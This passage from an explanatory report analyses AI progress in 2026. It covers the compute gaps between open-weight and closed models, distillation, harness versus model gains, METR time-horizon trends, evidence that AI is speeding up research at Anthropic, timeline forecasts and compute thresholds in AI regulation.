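| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | not listed |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. It slightly outscored Grok 4, which may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. It also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute.

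The ratio for the newest closed models is unknown. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos 5, 134 times the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which would be at most about ten times DeepSeek's figure.

### Distillation

Labs that trail the leaders can distil the leaders' models, using those models' answers as training data. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing it on a wide scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to offset limits on chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown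 rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a trailing developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't require much text, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation transfers some skills better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 14 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 93.9 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 for R1, and 59.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 in science. Measuring the lag mainly on mathematics would therefore make a distilled model look closer to its teacher than it is.

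Kimi K3 may show a similar weakness. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks and never managed to run code of its choice. The best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. That would make sense if the closed models' safeguards block answers about attacks, since a model trained on their answers would then have few examples to learn from. The two institutes tested the American models with some of these safeguards switched off.

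If distillation explains much of how open-weight models are catching up, they still depend on large-scale training that other developers paid for. Distillation also can't make them more capable than the models they learn from.

### Chips and copied methods

Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Moonshot's disclosures about Kimi K3 point to Nvidia chips made for export and to a second, unnamed supplier.

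Moonshot nevertheless chose to build a much larger model, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the company's technical report, explains that open models had stalled at around a trillion parameters and that more reinforcement learning at that size risked leaving them further behind closed ones. K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the security tests, though Moonshot changed more than the model's size.

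Leading AI companies and their followers learn methods from each other. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that leading companies also read the followers' papers and that American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

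### What the lag implies about scale and methods

A lag of a few months may seem to show that compute hardly matters. But the frontier moves so fast that even a large shortage of compute would cost a follower only months. Suppose the leader has r times the follower's training compute, both use equally good methods, the leader's compute grows c-fold a year and methods become m times more efficient each year. The leader had the follower's present effective compute

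ln(r) / ln(c × m)

years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Anson Ho's best guess for methods is tenfold. The next table also shows the lag with slower growth.

| Shortage of compute | Compute 5-fold, methods 10-fold | Compute constant, methods 10-fold | Compute 5-fold, methods 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 months | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |
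| 10-fold | 7.1 months | 12 months | 10.2 months |

Most measured lags fall within this range. If distillation reduces the effect of a tenfold compute shortage to that of a threefold one, the predicted lag is three to six months, close to the estimates from public benchmarks. A small lag would be evidence against the importance of scale only if it were much shorter than the lag predicted from the compute shortage.

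The answer depends heavily on the tests, as two models in the compute table show. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 after 8.5 months with about a seventh of the compute. If ordinary progress in methods cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, it would account for a factor of 5, leaving little to attribute to DeepSeek's own ingenuity or to distillation. By Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 after less than six months with an eleventh of the compute. At the same rate, ordinary progress would account for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of almost 4 that could come from distillation or from tuning to public benchmarks.

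A lasting lag also has more than one possible explanation. If methods were all that mattered and everyone learned them at once, followers would catch up as soon as they could train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. A longer lag means that followers lack compute, that leaders keep some methods and data to themselves, or both.

Two cases suggest that methods and skill account for part of the gap. GLM-5.1 uses the same base model as GLM-5, yet Iozzo found that it matched Claude Opus at finding bugs, which implies that better training after pretraining can close a gap without a larger model. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no export controls, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind when its weights came out, almost three times as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute on Ergo, but access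 to chips was not enough to put it ahead of Moonshot.

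## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI progress?

If scale drives progress, a forecaster should watch chip production, electricity supply and funding for both. If methods and harnesses drive it, progress can continue or even accelerate when those inputs grow more slowly.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. In February 2026, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that training compute and research staff would grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI took over some of the research.

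### A worked forecast

Suppose the best agent scores 50 per cent on a test today, and we want to forecast when the top score will reach 90 per cent, a rise of 2.2 in log-odds. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, log-odds rise by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in training compute. Five-fold yearly growth in compute, roughly the recent pace, therefore adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 5, or about 0.55, a year, while two-fold growth adds about 0.24.

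Better methods count as extra compute. Estimates of their effect range from a 1.6-fold to a 10-fold gain each year, which adds 0.16 to 0.79 to an agent's log-odds of success. The example assumes that better harnesses add 0 to 0.4 a year. A gain of 0.4 would raise an agent's score from 50 to about 60 per cent, and a gain of 0 is consistent with the studies in which a bare shell did as well as a commercial product.

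| Growth in training compute | Methods 1.6-fold, harness 0 | Methods 3-fold, harness 0.2 | Methods 10-fold, harness 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 2-fold a year | 5.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| None | 13.6 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

A drop from five-fold to two-fold growth in compute delays the result by almost two and a half years in the left column, but by little more than three months in the right column. Two forecasters who agree about the supply of chips can therefore predict dates that are years apart.

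The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because the sum treats the inputs as independent. The largest known improvements in methods help more at larger scale, and researchers need compute to find new ones. The slope also comes from an academic exam. With the flatter slope of 0.47 among larger models, the contributions from compute and methods would each shrink by about 40 per cent.

### Trends measured with a weak harness

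Most forecasters extrapolate from past scores, which depend on elicitation. Suppose a tester uses the same weak harness for years, and a better one would have raised every model's log-odds of success by the same amount. The measured trend has the right slope but is too low, so each milestone arrives earlier than forecast. If stronger models gain more from a good harness, as Claude Opus did in the Meta-Harness experiments, the slope is also too low.

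Pimpale and colleagues (2025) handled this by making separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Starace cites their figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified: 33 per cent with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds, or more than two years of five-fold growth in compute at the rate above. But it comes from one model on one test, and later comparisons between working harnesses mostly found much smaller gaps.

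Starace also cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) of 4,766 evaluation papers. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of the test. The best score on that index rose 15 points in the eleven months to October 2026, so the gap amounts to about eight months of progress. Weak harnesses are only one possible reason for the gap.

METR's forecasts have prompted an argument over whether a better harness improves performance more than waiting six months for a better model. Critics say that METR's plain harnesses don't capture what users get from products such as Claude Code. Defenders reply that METR put a lot of effort into its harnesses and beat many of the commercial ones then available, but still gained less than it would have by waiting six months for companies to improve their training.

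The growth of METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, can be used to compare gains from models with gains from the systems around them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows 3.2-fold in six months, so a new harness that took six months to build would have to more than triple the horizon to match that growth.

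METR's own changes of harness had a much smaller effect than that. It found no significant difference between its harnesses and two commercial products. When it moved its tests to new software for *Time Horizon 1.1*, o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, equal to about one month of progress at the current pace. GPT-4o had the largest relative change among five models, equal to a little over two months of progress.

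For ordinary programming tasks, then, waiting for a better model improves results more than building a better harness. The argument is weaker where a harness removes something the model relies on, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did. It also covers only what a harness adds to a finished model. Companies may gain more from a better harness by training a model inside it, and that gain would appear as an improvement in the model.

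### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

These results bear on one forecast based on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it cheaply. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though the forecast allows another year for it.

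The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the current pace, that would move the date of any milestone by more than four months in either direction.

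A larger uncertainty is whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

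Company data suggest that AI's time horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from that trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. If OpenAI's internal horizons grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would put them only five doublings, or 18 months, behind the trend. But Naam finds that they grew much more slowly between June and October.

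### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two weeks before the time-horizon update, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

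The main public evidence on whether AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

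*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

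The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models show one similar speed-up, in late 2025. If coding agents caused it, one would expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but it didn't. Anthropic may have just started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. On this account, the speed-up is a single step and gives no reason to expect another.

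The public scores fit both accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone look like one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump, but a late start on reasoning would also produce a lasting change in slope. METR's preference for AI assistance as the cause therefore rests mainly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

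### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In February it had estimated that real progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now estimate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR's figures, taken at face value, lead to this estimate, since 80 per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent.

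Their main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest forecast among them was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

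They reached these dates in several ways. "Research taste" in the table means judgement about which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Further speed-up from automation? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in research taste | no | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in automation of Anthropic's R&D tasks | no | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of AI speed-up | no | mid-2028 |
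| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | yes | February 2027 |

Three of the four dates require only that recent trends continue, not that automation accelerates progress further. They would still partly hold if nostalgebraist were right about the cause. The February date would not, because it is based only on model runs in which AI speeds up progress as much as METR estimates. Lifland and colleagues say the model's forecasts move later when the runs must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

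The forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also depends directly on the split between compute and methods. It expresses the requirement for fully automated coding as an amount of effective compute, so better methods bring that milestone closer, just as larger training runs do.

### Can research speed up without more compute?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. If training compute normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 50², or 2,500-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only 5-fold, efficiency has to grow 500-fold, which is 2.7 times its normal pace on the same scale. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3.

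Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

and with experiment compute on its old path, labour has to become 2.7², or about 7 times, as productive. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the figure towards 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models.

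The strongest argument that AI progress could accelerate without more compute builds on this result. Better models help researchers produce the next improvement sooner, and unlike chip factories, this loop has no construction time. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

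The strongest objection is that an idea has no value until someone tests it, and tests need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means all the compute used for research. A company whose researchers become several times more productive has a strong incentive to give them several times as many chips. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A rough check gives a similar result. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

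This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because final training runs use only a small part of companies' research compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen sharply, but the company hasn't disclosed how much of the increase went to experiments. Tadepalli therefore argues partly from what Anthropic had reason to do.

Even Greenblatt's formula doesn't make compute a hard limit. With a fixed supply of chips, a tenfold gain in labour still speeds up progress in methods 3.5-fold, and a hundredfold gain speeds it up almost 13-fold. The formula's most doubtful assumption is that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes of the past decade gained most of their value at large scale. If the next ones behave the same way, small tests will understate their value, and an AI researcher with excellent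 ideas will still have to wait for a large cluster. If small experiments instead predict large ones well, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can produce a lot of progress on existing chips.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The California and New York laws use a threshold of 10²⁶. These thresholds identify capable systems well if scale determines capability, but they miss more of them as methods and harnesses contribute more.

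Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the EU's training-compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both much more capable, are below it. Sam McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below even the higher American threshold.

A fixed training-compute threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, in two years a developer will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁵ today. If they improve tenfold a year, it will need only 10²³. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many small developers with unremarkable models. The threshold also doesn't count improvements to harnesses, since a customer who builds a better one does no training. By the slope in the worked example, the gap between low and high elicitation for Sonnet 3.5 was equivalent to a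 34-fold increase in training compute.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, while nobody can measure a model's capability until it exists. A threshold can therefore serve as a first filter before testing. The EU's law allows for this approach, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Neither kind of threshold covers the research. If research compute limits AI-driven progress, rules could cap or monitor it instead of the size of single training runs, and Tadepalli's analysis supports this approach. Regulators would need figures that companies have mostly kept secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee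 their agents.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the pace of progress as a trigger. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. A trigger based on pace detects progress from any source, including better methods on old chips. But the second condition depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from compute, and Tadepalli and METR disagree about that.
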